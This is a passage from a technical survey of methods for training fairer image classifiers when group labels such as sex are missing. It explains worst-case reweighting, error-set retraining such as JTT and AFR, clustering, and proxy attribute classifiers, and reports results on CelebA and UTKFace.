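In practice, developers train with a graded loss, which grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer, and worst-case training then does change the classifier. Hashimoto and colleagues consider every way of reweighting the data in which the average of (weight − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)². This covers every group with a share of at least α. The worst case over all these weightings equals the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

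C · √(average of [max(ℓ − η, 0)]²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

An image whose loss ℓ is below η adds nothing to the sum being averaged, and an image with a larger loss adds (ℓ − η)². With η = 0.5, a loss of 0.3 adds nothing, a loss of 1 adds 0.25, and a loss of 2 adds 2.25.

Hu and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary training with a loss that penalizes large errors more steeply. It can give more weight to a disadvantaged group, but also to blurred pictures and wrong labels. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses, because training then concentrates on them.

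Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for services whose users leave if the service works badly for them, and it had some success in that setting. They trained autocomplete programs on tweets in African-American and standard American English and asked 1,000 crowd workers to try them. In a simulation based on the answers, the method raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. But they call it unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers, such as those for loans or admissions, because the worst-served people it finds may not be a group that suffers discrimination.

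### Looking for mistakes that have something in common

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) narrows the set of possible groups by assuming that a fairly simple function of a person's features and target value can pick out the disadvantaged group. Scattered mistakes don't fit this description, so the method should ignore them.

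Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains two models in turn. The learner predicts the target. The adversary f looks at the features and the target and returns a number between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of each example:

weight of example i = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / [f(x₁, y₁) + … + f(xₙ, yₙ)]

The adversary adjusts f to maximize the learner's weighted loss, and the learner then tries to reduce it. If f is 0.1 for three people and 0.7 for a fourth, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 added to each weight keeps everyone in the training. Because f is a simple function, it can't raise one person's weight without also raising those of similar people.

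Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three tables, covering income, law school and reoffending, and measured the lowest AUC among groups defined by race and sex:

| Table | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.7% | 84.3% | 88.1% |
| LSAC (law school) | 79.0% | 63.8% | 79.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.4% | 57.2% | 65.8% |

ARL did better than DRO on all three tabular datasets. Compared with ordinary training, its gains were small on Adult and LSAC, and it did slightly worse on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that it did worse on COMPAS because the reoffending labels are unreliable and because the other columns and the target are less predictive of race. A linear model could predict race from them with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC.

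Both methods are vulnerable to wrong labels, because a correct prediction looks like a mistake when the label is wrong. Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped different shares of the labels in the Adult dataset, with α set to 20% for DRO. The two methods performed about equally until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Above that level, DRO became much worse, while ARL declined less.

ARL copes better with random label errors than with systematic ones. Its adversary could learn to recognise the older-looking men whom CelebA's annotators labelled "Young", and ARL would then give those images more weight, pushing the classifier to reproduce the annotators' double standard.

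A network can easily predict sex from faces, so they seem to meet ARL's main assumption. But a linear adversary is unlikely to predict sex from raw pixels, and Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more flexible one may overfit to outliers. A large network can also fit every training picture, leaving no region of high loss for the adversary to find. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent such a fit for Group DRO to work, and methods without group labels probably need the same precaution.

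### Later refinements

CVaR training learns only from the worst-served share α of the pictures at each step, so it ignores most of the data when α is small. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each picture by its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the network's parameters. The method averages the gradients of the worst-served share and gives a picture more weight the more closely its own gradient aligns with that average. A picture with a small loss can therefore still affect training if learning from it helps the worst-served people.

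One experiment tested several methods on CelebA, with hair colour as the target. The groups were the four combinations of sex and the label "Young", and the smallest made up 7.23% of the data. The methods without group labels received no information about the groups except this percentage.

| Method | Group labels in training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (sex and age) |
|---|---|---|---|
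| DRO | No | 52.2% | 45.9% |
| CVaR | No | 69.0% | 64.8% |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | No | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | No | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| Minimax Pareto Fairness | Yes | 92.9% | 91.6% |

Blind Pareto Fairness also uses an adversary to set the weights, but gives every picture a minimum weight. The best methods without labels came within about a point of the one with labels. This does not show that they protect small subgroups, because the comparison does not divide the groups by hair colour, and a method can do badly on blond men without much effect on its average for men. The comparison also has no result for ordinary training, so we cannot tell how much any of these methods improved on it.

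Someone still has to choose α. Li and colleagues suggest a survey in which nobody's answer reveals their sex. Each person flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If a share β answers "female", the true share of women is about 2β − 1/2, so 45% "female" answers would mean about 40% are women. This works only if developers can reach the people in the pictures, which is unrealistic for photographs collected from the web.

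Other refinements deal with outliers. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) links each example to others with similar gradients, then spreads the adversary's weight on each example, including any mislabelled one, across those links. Li and colleagues also offer a version that removes examples whose gradients are far from all others, but they caution that it can mistake members of a minority for outliers if it processes only a small batch at a time. The risk is greatest for subgroups like CelebA's blond men, who may be outnumbered by mislabelled examples.

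### Why these methods aim at accuracy and not at parity

The worst-served share of a dataset can be identified without group labels, because it depends only on each person's loss. The gap between two groups also depends on how well the classifier serves the better-off group, and therefore on who belongs to that group. Li and colleagues point out that a floor on accuracy limits the gap, since two groups that both have at least 80% accuracy can't differ by more than 20 points. But this limit is loose, and training to raise the floor need not bring the groups closer together. If the smile detector improved from finding 75% of men's smiles to 80%, and from 95% of women's to 100%, both groups would be better off but the equal opportunity gap would still be 20 points.

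Many of these researchers also prefer the worst-case goal for its own sake. Hashimoto's and Lahoti's teams both cite the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Levelling down does nothing for that group, so it can count as progress under parity but not under this standard. When Tomar used the group labels to adjust decision thresholds and equalise the odds between groups, accuracy fell by 13.3 points overall and by the same amount in the worst-off combination of race and sex.

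Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with MinDiff, a method that uses group labels to narrow gaps. On Adult, MinDiff kept the gap in false positive rates between the sexes to at most 5 points, but its worst-off group had an AUC of 83.5%, compared with 86.7% under ordinary training and 88.1% under ARL. On the law school dataset, the worst-off group's AUC was slightly higher under MinDiff (80.5%) than under ARL (79.8%), so narrowing a gap does not always hurt that group.

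## Can the disadvantaged group be found from a model's own mistakes?

Adversarially reweighted learning searches for high losses while the classifier trains. A simpler approach is to train an ordinary classifier briefly and look at which training pictures it gets wrong. In the 90% set from the second section, 18,000 pictures show smiling women or unsmiling men, and 2,000 show unsmiling women or smiling men. A network that relied only on sex would label every woman smiling and every man unsmiling. It would misclassify exactly those 2,000 pictures, and its predictions would also reveal each person's sex.

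Real networks also use the mouth, so their mistakes identify the disadvantaged group less reliably. The reliability also depends on when in training the mistakes are collected. Very early on, a network gets all kinds of pictures wrong, and later it memorises the exceptions. By the end of training, Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour network misclassified only one or two of the 1,387 blond men in its training set.

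### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into an algorithm, JTT. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the work on CelebA.) It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes over the training set.
2. Put every training picture that the network misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Train a second network on data that contains each picture in E λ times and every other picture once.

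The second network therefore minimises

λ · [sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the pictures in E] + [sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over all other pictures]

The training pictures need no group labels, but Liu and colleagues use a validation set with group labels to choose T and λ. For hair colour on CelebA, they report that blond men made up 9.4% of the error set, about ten times their share of the training data. The other figures in this table follow from the ratios they give for each subgroup.

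| Subgroup | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share of the subgroup that the first network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 95% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | about 76% | about 47% |
| Dark-haired men | 41.1% | about 13% | about 3% |
| Dark-haired women | 44.0% | under 1% | about 0.1% |

The error set contains almost all the blond men, but about three quarters of it is blond women, who fit the pattern linking blond hair to women. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misses these women because blond hair is rare in the data. When λ is 20, blond men make up about 6% of the second network's training data and blond women about 53%. Raising λ further can't push the blond men's share above 9.4%, which is their share of the error set.

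An experiment with the bird pictures described earlier suggests that the extra pictures with the rare label are still useful. Removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-subgroup accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each picture in the error set with a random one from the same subgroup lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of subgroups seems to matter much more than the specific pictures.

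The CVaR method from the previous section also puts weight on the pictures with the highest losses, but it selects them again at every step. The best setting Liu and colleagues found for CelebA selected 0.852% of the training pictures, or about 1,387, which is the same as the number of blond men. Only 13% of the blond men were among the pictures selected.

To test whether the repeated selection was to blame, they updated JTT's error set during the second round of training on the bird pictures. Worst-subgroup accuracy was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 passes and 88.6% when every 50. They have no explanation for why a fixed set works better.

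### Other ways to use the mistakes

Learning from Failure (LfF), a 2020 method, trains two networks side by side. The first network's loss makes it concentrate on pictures it already finds easy. If p is the probability it gives to the correct answer, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss of −log p, this multiplies each picture's push on the network by p^q. With q = 0.7, a picture with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network has little reason to learn the exceptions.

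The second network learns with the usual loss, and each picture gets the weight

(first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

with both losses measured as −log p. Suppose the first network gives the right answer for a blond man a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5. His weight is 0.77. For a dark-haired woman with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09. Liu and colleagues consider JTT simpler because it selects the pictures once and doesn't need a deliberately biased network.

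EIIL uses an ordinary model's mistakes to split the pictures into two environments, so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the target differs as much as possible between them. It then applies invariant risk minimisation to these environments. If the model relies on sex, the split roughly separates people who fit the pattern linking sex to the target from those who don't. If the model relies on the valid feature instead, the split is misleading, which explains why EIIL fails on one of Lin and colleagues' two datasets.

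Qiu and colleagues' method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), avoids the problem of when to stop. They train an ordinary network to completion on 80% of the training set and test it on the other 20%. The network has not had a chance to memorise these pictures, so its weaknesses are still visible. They then freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on the 20%, giving each picture a weight proportional to

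β_y · e^(−γp)

As before, p is the probability of the correct answer. γ sets how much extra weight difficult pictures get, and β_y is 1 divided by the number of pictures with that target value. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9 and the same target value. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one. AFR took about 6% longer than ordinary training on average, while JTT took about three times as long.

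The table shows the results that Liu et al. and Qiu et al. report on CelebA's hair-colour task. All the methods were tuned on a labelled validation set, but only Group DRO used group labels in training.

| Method | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| CVaR | 64.4% | 82.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 88.0% |
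| Automatic feature reweighting | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 92.9% |

JTT correctly classifies about 61 more of the 180 blond men in the test set than ordinary training does, but it makes roughly 1,500 more mistakes overall. AFR does about as well for blond men with far fewer extra mistakes. The loss in overall accuracy can be larger on other data. Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source of an image was a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, while mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

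AFR and JTT may be close to the limit for methods that only change the weights of pictures. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the weights that best balanced CelebA's four subgroups, using only the ordinary model's predictions and the hair-colour labels, but it could not balance them. Blond women are also difficult for the model and far outnumber blond men, so any weight large enough for the men gives the women too much influence. When the researchers used the true subgroups to set the weights, worst-subgroup accuracy reached 86%.

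Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) avoids this limit by comparing pairs of pictures. If two people have the same hair colour but the first network classified them differently, CNC trains the second network to represent them similarly. If they have different hair colours but the first network classified them the same way, CNC trains the second network to represent them differently. CNC nearly matches Group DRO's accuracy on blond men, but its overall accuracy is lower and it takes several times as long as ordinary training.

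### Groups in the features

A network's internal features may reveal groups that can't be identified from its answers. GEORGE, another method from 2020, uses an ordinary network's features to cluster the pictures with each target value, then treats the clusters as groups and trains to improve performance on the worst one. For "not blond", one cluster might contain mostly men and another mostly women, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

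Alexander Amini and colleagues used rarity instead of mistakes in a 2019 method for detecting faces. Their network learns to summarise each face as a short list of numbers, without labels for sex or skin tone. The method then draws a face for training with a probability proportional to the product, over all the numbers in its list, of

1 / (Q + α)

Q measures how common that value is among the training faces, and α is a constant that limits the effect of very rare values. Unusual faces therefore appear more often in training, whether or not the classifier performs poorly on them. This does not help a group that is common in the training data but that the classifier performs poorly on.

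In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict sex from each layer's features. Early layers generally allowed better predictions than late ones, so they clustered the images by their early features. They trained the network to make the early features of every cluster with the same target value resemble that value's late features, which makes the clusters more alike, rather than reweighting the clusters. For wavy hair on CelebA, accuracy in the worst of the four subgroups was about 10 points higher than with the next best method.

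They also tested skin tone on 16,012 photographs of skin conditions, 11,060 showing lighter skin and 4,952 showing darker skin. Their method did best, but its accuracy in the worst subgroup was only 59.2%, about 3 points above the runner-up's.

A second dataset can make the search for groups easier. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to produce a guess s at the spurious attribute. The guess should be closely linked to the target y in the training data, and this link should be different in a comparison dataset with another mix of people. Their method maximises

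I(y; s) + γ · KL(P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s))

I measures how much the guess reveals about the target, and γ weights the second term, which measures how much that link changes between the two sets. Suppose the training set is the 90% set and the comparison set has a 60% correlation. Among women, 90% smile in the first and 60% in the second, so guessing sex makes the second term large. If the two sets contain equal shares of smiling people, mouth shape is linked to smiling in the same way in both, so guessing it adds nothing to that term.

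This method, GIC, reached 89.4% accuracy on CelebA's worst subgroup when its developers could tune it with labels, slightly above Group DRO. But a comparison set with blurrier pictures would also change the link between mouths and smiles, and GIC could then mistake the mouth, a valid feature, for a spurious one. Han and Zou suggest that developers without a second dataset can sample one unevenly from the training data. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that this can't work for every dataset, because the sampling adds no information beyond the developer's assumption about which pictures to draw.

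### Recent methods

Some newer work returns to mistakes. *Fair Classification Without Sensitive Attribute Labels via Dynamic Reweighting* (2026) objects that JTT's fixed error set goes out of date as the second network learns. Its method divides the training pictures again after every pass, into those the current network gets right and those it gets wrong. Each picture in a set then has the weight

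(average loss in the set) / (number of pictures in the set)

This weighting has the advantage of needing no λ. If 2,000 of 20,000 pictures are wrong with an average loss of 2, and the rest have an average loss of 0.1, each mistake counts 180 times as much as a correct answer. If later only 200 are wrong, still with an average loss of 2, and the rest average 0.01, each mistake counts 19,800 times as much. Many of those remaining mistakes may be pictures with wrong labels.

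The argument for updating also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' experiment on birds, where frequent updates did harm, although the two methods set their weights differently. *Fair Classification Without Sensitive Attribute Labels via Dynamic Reweighting* leaves seven targets, including "Bald" and "Mustache", out of its CelebA tests because they have subgroups with few or no pictures. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works for the rarest subgroups.

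Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use weights much like AFR's but limit what retraining can change. Their method, MARLA, finds the few directions in the network's features along which the heavily weighted pictures vary most. It then adds a correction to the ordinary model's scores:

new scores = old scores + Aᵀ · Vᵀ · e(x)

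Here e(x) is the list of features for picture x, V contains the chosen directions, and A is a small table of numbers that training adjusts. On the bird pictures, this method reached 90.1% accuracy in the worst subgroup, compared with 82.0% when training could change the whole last layer.

In a further test on CelebA, with no group labels even for choosing settings, MARLA raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% with no loss of overall accuracy. JTT reached only 48.3%, less than ordinary training. MARLA's result is the best evidence so far that a model's mistakes can be used to help a small subgroup that nobody has labelled. However, the task has a strong correlation, and Gourabathina and colleagues warn that MARLA needs failures to be concentrated in a few directions.

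Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, leave the trained model completely unchanged. Their method needs a held-out set of pictures with hair-colour labels:

1. Cut the pictures that the model calls blond into patches, and describe the network's response to them as a mixture of ten recurring patterns, called concepts. Do the same for the pictures it calls not blond.
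2. For each picture the model gets wrong, calculate how its features would have to change to move the answer towards the right one.
3. Give a concept a high score if this change tends to add it when the model has missed blond hair and remove it when the model has wrongly reported blond hair.
4. When a new picture comes in, subtract the high-scoring concepts from its features before the last layer makes the prediction.

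The third step assumes that blond hair is visible in images of blond people whom the model fails to classify as blond. These images are then more likely to lack something else that the model wrongly associates with blond hair.

On CelebA, Vitry and colleagues' method of removing selected concepts raised accuracy for the worst subgroup from 43.4% to 53.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave a worst-subgroup accuracy of 45.4% on average, with a very wide spread. Last-layer retraining with group labels (DFR) reaches 88.3%, so it is a much better option for a developer who can retrain the model and label some pictures. Vitry and colleagues' method is more useful to someone who has a finished model and wants to know what it may be relying on.

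The concepts it found do not correspond closely to sex. One seemed to capture the shape and length of hair, another dark backgrounds, and others lips or eye make-up. No concept scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 (no relation to the CelebA label "Male") to 1 (a perfect match), and the dark-background concept scored 0.32. Vitry and colleagues suggest that information about sex is spread across the face, so small patches cannot capture it as one concept. Removing these concepts may reduce bias between men and women, but they would be poor substitutes for sex labels when measuring that bias.

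Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, use no labels for sex or age in training, but they use labels for other attributes. Their method trains an ordinary classifier, then finds which of these other attributes has the largest accuracy gap between its values. It can add a second attribute that is statistically independent of the first. Each combination of the target and the chosen attributes, such as "necktie, big nose", becomes its own class, and the network learns to separate these classes. The researchers then train the final classifier on the network's features.

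For neckties on CelebA, the method with two extra attributes raised accuracy for men from 82.0% to 91.5%, while accuracy for women stayed at 99.9%. Training with sex labels raised accuracy for men to 91.3%. But the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline. Its accuracy was identical to Learning from Failure's for both sexes and both age groups on all three CelebA targets in the detailed comparison, probably because both models always predicted "no". If so, the ordinary classifier's accuracy gap between men and women mostly reflects how many more men wear neckties.

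The chosen attributes were also poor stand-ins for sex in some cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, their association with sex was 0.19 and 0.42 for the necktie classifier, and 0.11 and 0.07 for the grey-hair classifier. Both classifiers still became more accurate for men. Choosing attributes at random or using none left larger gaps, so the extra labels did help, but the method can evidently improve results without separating the men from the women in the data. Averaged over 38 CelebA targets, the gap in error rates across combinations of sex and age fell only from 8.4 to 7.0 points.

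### Mistakes with other causes

An error set also contains pictures with wrong labels. Among CelebA's duplicate faces, at least 1.1% of the blond-hair labels are wrong. If the same rate holds across the training set, about 1,800 of its blond-hair labels are wrong, more than its 1,387 blond men. A perfect hair-colour classifier's error set would contain only mislabelled pictures, and training on extra copies of them would make the classifier worse.

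Blurred faces and unusual lighting also cause mistakes in every group. These mistakes make a disadvantaged group harder to find in the error set when they are spread evenly, and when they are not, a developer can mistake a cluster of poor pictures for such a group. Clustering does not remove the problem, because outliers and noisy pictures affect the size and shape of clusters. Bayasi and colleagues give this as one reason they avoid reweighting clusters. Gourabathina and colleagues name wrong labels as a weakness of MARLA but do not measure their effect.

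A group is even harder to find when the classifier is only slightly less accurate for it. Suppose a smile detector is wrong 13% of the time for a group that makes up 5.8% of people, and 10% of the time for everyone else. The group then accounts for 7.4% of the mistakes, hardly more than its share of the data. With λ = 20, JTT would give the group's members an average weight of 3.5 and everyone else 2.9. When classifying hair colour, the same λ would give blond men an average weight of about 19 and dark-haired women about 1.

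Trying to find the disadvantaged group from a model's own mistakes can reduce worst-group accuracy. In tabular data on heart patients, Gourabathina and colleagues found that ordinary training was 95.1% accurate overall and 93.3% accurate in the worst group by age and sex. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 67.2% and AFR's was 52.7% when they were tuned without group labels. With group labels for tuning, they reached 90.2% and 87.6%, still below ordinary training. MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 94.2%, too close to the ordinary result to count as a clear improvement.

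Clusters may not reveal the disadvantaged group when the sensitive attribute has little correlation with the target. *Fair Classification Without Sensitive Attribute Labels via Dynamic Reweighting* argues that clusters are less likely to match such an attribute, because separating people by it does less to help the network predict the target. A developer who finds no suspicious clusters therefore can't conclude that the model serves every group well.

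### Evidence on body type

Studies of these methods treat body type as a label to predict, and they measure fairness between men and women. Bayasi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict CelebA's "Double Chin" label and averaged accuracy over the four combinations of that label and sex. Ordinary training scored 64.6%. Learning from Failure, which uses the model's mistakes, scored 68.5%, and GEORGE, which uses clustering, did much better at 76.2%. Bayasi and colleagues' own method scored 86.2% without sex labels, while Group DRO, a strong method that used them, scored 83.2%.

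*FineFACE* (Manzoor and Rattani, 2024) predicts "Chubby" with a network that combines fine detail from its early layers with larger shapes from its late ones, without looking for groups or mistakes. Accuracy for whichever sex had the lower score rose from 89.3% to 95.6%. The first figure is only slightly better than always answering "no", which would be right for about 88% of men in CelebA, because about 12% of them have the label.

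Neither experiment tests whether a smile or hair-colour classifier works worse for heavier people, or whether they could be found as a group from its mistakes. In CelebA, such a test would also have to separate body type from sex, because most of the faces labelled chubby are men's. The 5.8% group in the example above is the same size as CelebA's "Chubby" group, and a three-percentage-point difference in its error rate would be easy to miss.

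## Can the missing attribute be predicted from the image?

Developers can use an attribute classifier to predict a sensitive attribute, such as sex, directly from the picture, rather than rely on a model's mistakes as indirect evidence of who belongs to which group. The classifier's predictions can serve as proxy labels, which stand in for the missing group labels. With a proxy label for every picture, a developer can measure gaps between groups and use methods that need group labels, such as Group DRO or a fairness penalty. How well this works depends on how many proxy labels are wrong and on which people get the wrong ones.

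### How wrong labels shrink a gap

The invented smile detector from the first section flags 61% of 500 women and 33% of 500 men, a demographic parity gap of 28 points. Suppose an attribute classifier gets the sex wrong for a fraction e of the women and the same fraction of the men, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's answers. Because the groups are equal in size, a share 1 − e of the people it labels women really are women, and the rest are men. If p_w and p_m are the true rates, the measured rates are

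labelled women: (1 − e) · p_w + e · p_m

labelled men: (1 − e) · p_m + e · p_w

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − 2e) · (p_w − p_m)

| Wrong proxy labels | Flagged, labelled women | Flagged, labelled men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 33.0% | 28.0 points |
| 2% | 60.4% | 33.6% | 26.9 points |
| 30% | 52.6% | 41.4% | 11.2 points |
| 50% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 0 points |

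A developer who knows e can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2e, and a small labelled sample is enough to estimate e roughly. The division also magnifies random error, by a factor of 2.5 when e is 30%.

Small groups suffer more from the same error rate. In general, the true gap shrinks by the factor

P(in the group | labelled in it) − P(in the group | labelled outside it)

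CelebA's "Chubby" label covers 5.8% of the training faces. An attribute classifier that was right about 95% of the faces with this label and 95% of those without it would still be wrong about almost half of the people it called chubby, because faces without the label are far more common. The measured gap would be 0.54 times the true gap, so a 3-point gap would look like 1.6 points.

Blond men are affected in the same way. If a sex classifier mislabels 2% of CelebA's test pictures, it adds about 50 of the 2,480 blond women to the 176 blond men it labels correctly. A hair-colour model with about 45% accuracy on blond men and 85% on blond women would then seem to have about 54% accuracy on blond men.

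### When the two models make related mistakes

If the attribute classifier's mistakes are independent of the detector's answers, even a poor proxy can help to remove a gap, because a measured gap of zero means the true gap is also zero, unless the proxy's error rate e is exactly one half. Accepting a small measured gap is riskier, because the true gap is larger. At e = 30%, a measured gap of 5 points means a true gap of 12.5 points.

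Independence is doubtful for images, because both models use the same pixels and the same image features can cause errors in both. Suppose many of the men's photographs are dark. The smile detector rarely reports a smile in a dark photograph, and the attribute classifier often labels the person a woman. If the classifier labels as women 149 of the 335 men not flagged as smiling, and makes no other mistakes, the detector flags 305 of the 649 people labelled women and 165 of the 351 labelled men. Both rates are 47.0%. The true gap is still 28 points, but a demographic parity penalty based on these labels would have no gap to correct. Independent mistakes at the same overall rate would have left a measured gap of about 20 points.

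Shared cues can also exaggerate a gap. If both models associate short hair with men, the attribute classifier labels short-haired women as men, and the smile detector misses more of their smiles. Those missed smiles are then counted as errors on men.

If the two groups are equal in size and remain equal under the predicted labels, the measured demographic parity gap differs from the true gap by at most 2e, where e is the share of images given the wrong group label. An error rate of 2% could shift the measured gap by at most 4 percentage points, but an error rate of 30% could shift it by up to 60, so a measured gap of zero would be little evidence that the true gap is small.

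### Labelling a fraction of the pictures

A developer with some group labels can train an attribute classifier on them and predict the rest. Jung and colleagues use its predictions only where it is confident:

1. Train the attribute classifier on 80% of the pictures that have group labels.
2. On the other 20%, find the confidence threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
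3. For each picture without a group label, use the predicted label if the confidence is above the threshold.
4. Otherwise draw a label at random, in proportion to how common each group is among labelled pictures with the same target value.
5. Train the final classifier with any method that needs group labels.

With the random draw, the classifier still learns the target from uncertain pictures, but on average they don't affect the fairness calculation. In the invented test, 300 of the 500 smiling people are women, so the fourth step would label an uncertain smiling face "woman" with probability 0.6 and "man" with probability 0.4. If the detector finds the smile, this adds an average of 0.6/300 to the women's true positive rate and 0.4/200 to the men's. Both equal 0.002, so on average the picture doesn't change the gap.

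Suppose instead that a smiling face is 70% likely to be a woman's. Its correct contribution to the gap is 0.7/300 − 0.3/200, or about 0.0008. Labelling it "woman" contributes 0.0033, which is further from the correct value than the zero from a random draw. At 80% the predicted label and the random draw are equally far off, and above that the predicted label is better. Jung and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups, but they assume an attribute classifier that gives the true probabilities.

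They tested the method on UTKFace, predicting which of three age bands a person belonged to and comparing four ethnic groups. The gap here is the largest difference in accuracy between two ethnic groups within any age band. Ordinary training had a gap of 39.0 points. For the last step they used MFD, a method that trains the network to give the groups similar features. The results by share of labelled pictures are averages over four runs:

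| How they handled missing group labels | 80% labelled | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left those pictures out | 26.3 points | 26.8 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Drew every missing label at random | 25.5 points | 29.3 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
| Used every predicted label | 25.8 points | 27.5 | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| Used only confident predictions | 24.5 points | 24.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

With all the labels, the gap was 24.0 points. Using only confident predictions came within about 3 points of this with a tenth of the labels. Accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.2% using every prediction and 73.9% leaving pictures out.

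Replacing the attribute classifier's doubtful predictions with random ones worked better, even though it made the labels slightly less accurate. With 10% of the pictures labelled, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 75.2%. Jung and colleagues also simulated an attribute classifier that was as accurate as the real one but made its mistakes at random. Training with its labels gave a clearly smaller gap than training with all the real predictions, which is good evidence that related mistakes do more harm than random ones. The pictures on which the real classifier was least confident were often of poor quality or showed faces that were badly lit or turned away, and such pictures are also hard for a target classifier.

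On CelebA, where the groups were men and women and the target was blond hair, the predicted labels worked well even without a confidence threshold:

| How they handled missing group labels | 25% labelled | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left those pictures out | 7.8 points | 5.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Drew every missing label at random | 20.0 points | 26.7 | 27.2 | 31.7 |
| Used every predicted label | 9.4 points | 10.3 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
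| Used only confident predictions | 8.1 points | 7.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

With all the labels, the gap was 8.3 points. One percent of the training set is about 1,630 pictures, and a random sample of that size would include only about 14 of blond men, so the method needs far fewer labels than CelebA provides. The confidence threshold may matter little here. These figures average only two runs, and one point corresponds to about two of the 180 blond men in the test set. When Jung and colleagues replaced MFD with another fairness method, FairHSIC, using every prediction gave a slightly smaller gap than using only confident ones at three of the four label shares. With a third method, which reweights the pictures, using only confident predictions was better at all four.

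The unlabelled pictures can also come from elsewhere. Jung and colleagues added 73,377 FairFace pictures, with age labels but no ethnicity labels, to UTKFace's 20,813 training pictures:

| Training | Accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, UTKFace only | 80.3% | 39.0 points |
| MFD, UTKFace only | 83.5% | 25.0 points |
| Ordinary, with FairFace added | 81.2% | 24.0 points |
| MFD and confident predictions, with FairFace added | 84.4% | 19.5 points |

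Adding a large dataset with good ethnic balance narrowed the gap as much as the fairness method did, without any ethnicity labels in training. Using both was better still. However, Jung and colleagues warn that an attribute classifier may perform worse when the unlabelled images differ from those it was trained on.

### Borrowing an attribute classifier from another dataset

A developer with no group labels can train the attribute classifier on a different dataset. Hwang, Park and colleagues, in *Exploiting Transferable Knowledge for Fairness-aware Image Classification*, trained one on UTKFace to predict sex, race and age, and used it to train a fairer classifier on CelebA. The attribute classifier was not very accurate on UTKFace's own test images, where it was right about sex 86% of the time, race 73% and age band 57%, with most bands covering ten years.

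Their method uses this network's features instead of its final answers, in two ways. For the first, training repeatedly takes three CelebA pictures, a reference picture and two others. Suppose the reference picture shows a young woman and the others show another young woman and an older man. The attribute network's features place the two women close together and the man further away. The new classifier learns to do the opposite, by minimising

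max(d(reference, man) − d(reference, other woman) + α, 0)

where d is the distance between two pictures in the new classifier's features and α is a margin. This discourages the classifier from arranging faces by sex or age.

The second part sorts the CelebA pictures into two clusters by the attribute network's features and trains the new classifier to give both clusters similar features. It does not try to match a cluster to a particular sex, race or age, so the two clusters may mix all three.

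The target was CelebA's "Attractive" label:

| Training | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 89.6% | 25.7 points |
| With an attribute network from UTKFace | 87.3% | 97.5% | 10.2 points |
| With an attribute network from CelebA's sex labels | 88.5% | 97.8% | 9.3 points |

Using an attribute network trained on other data gave results only about a point worse than training it on CelebA's own labels. For "Young", the gap fell from 20.6 points to 5.6, even though the network predicted age poorly.

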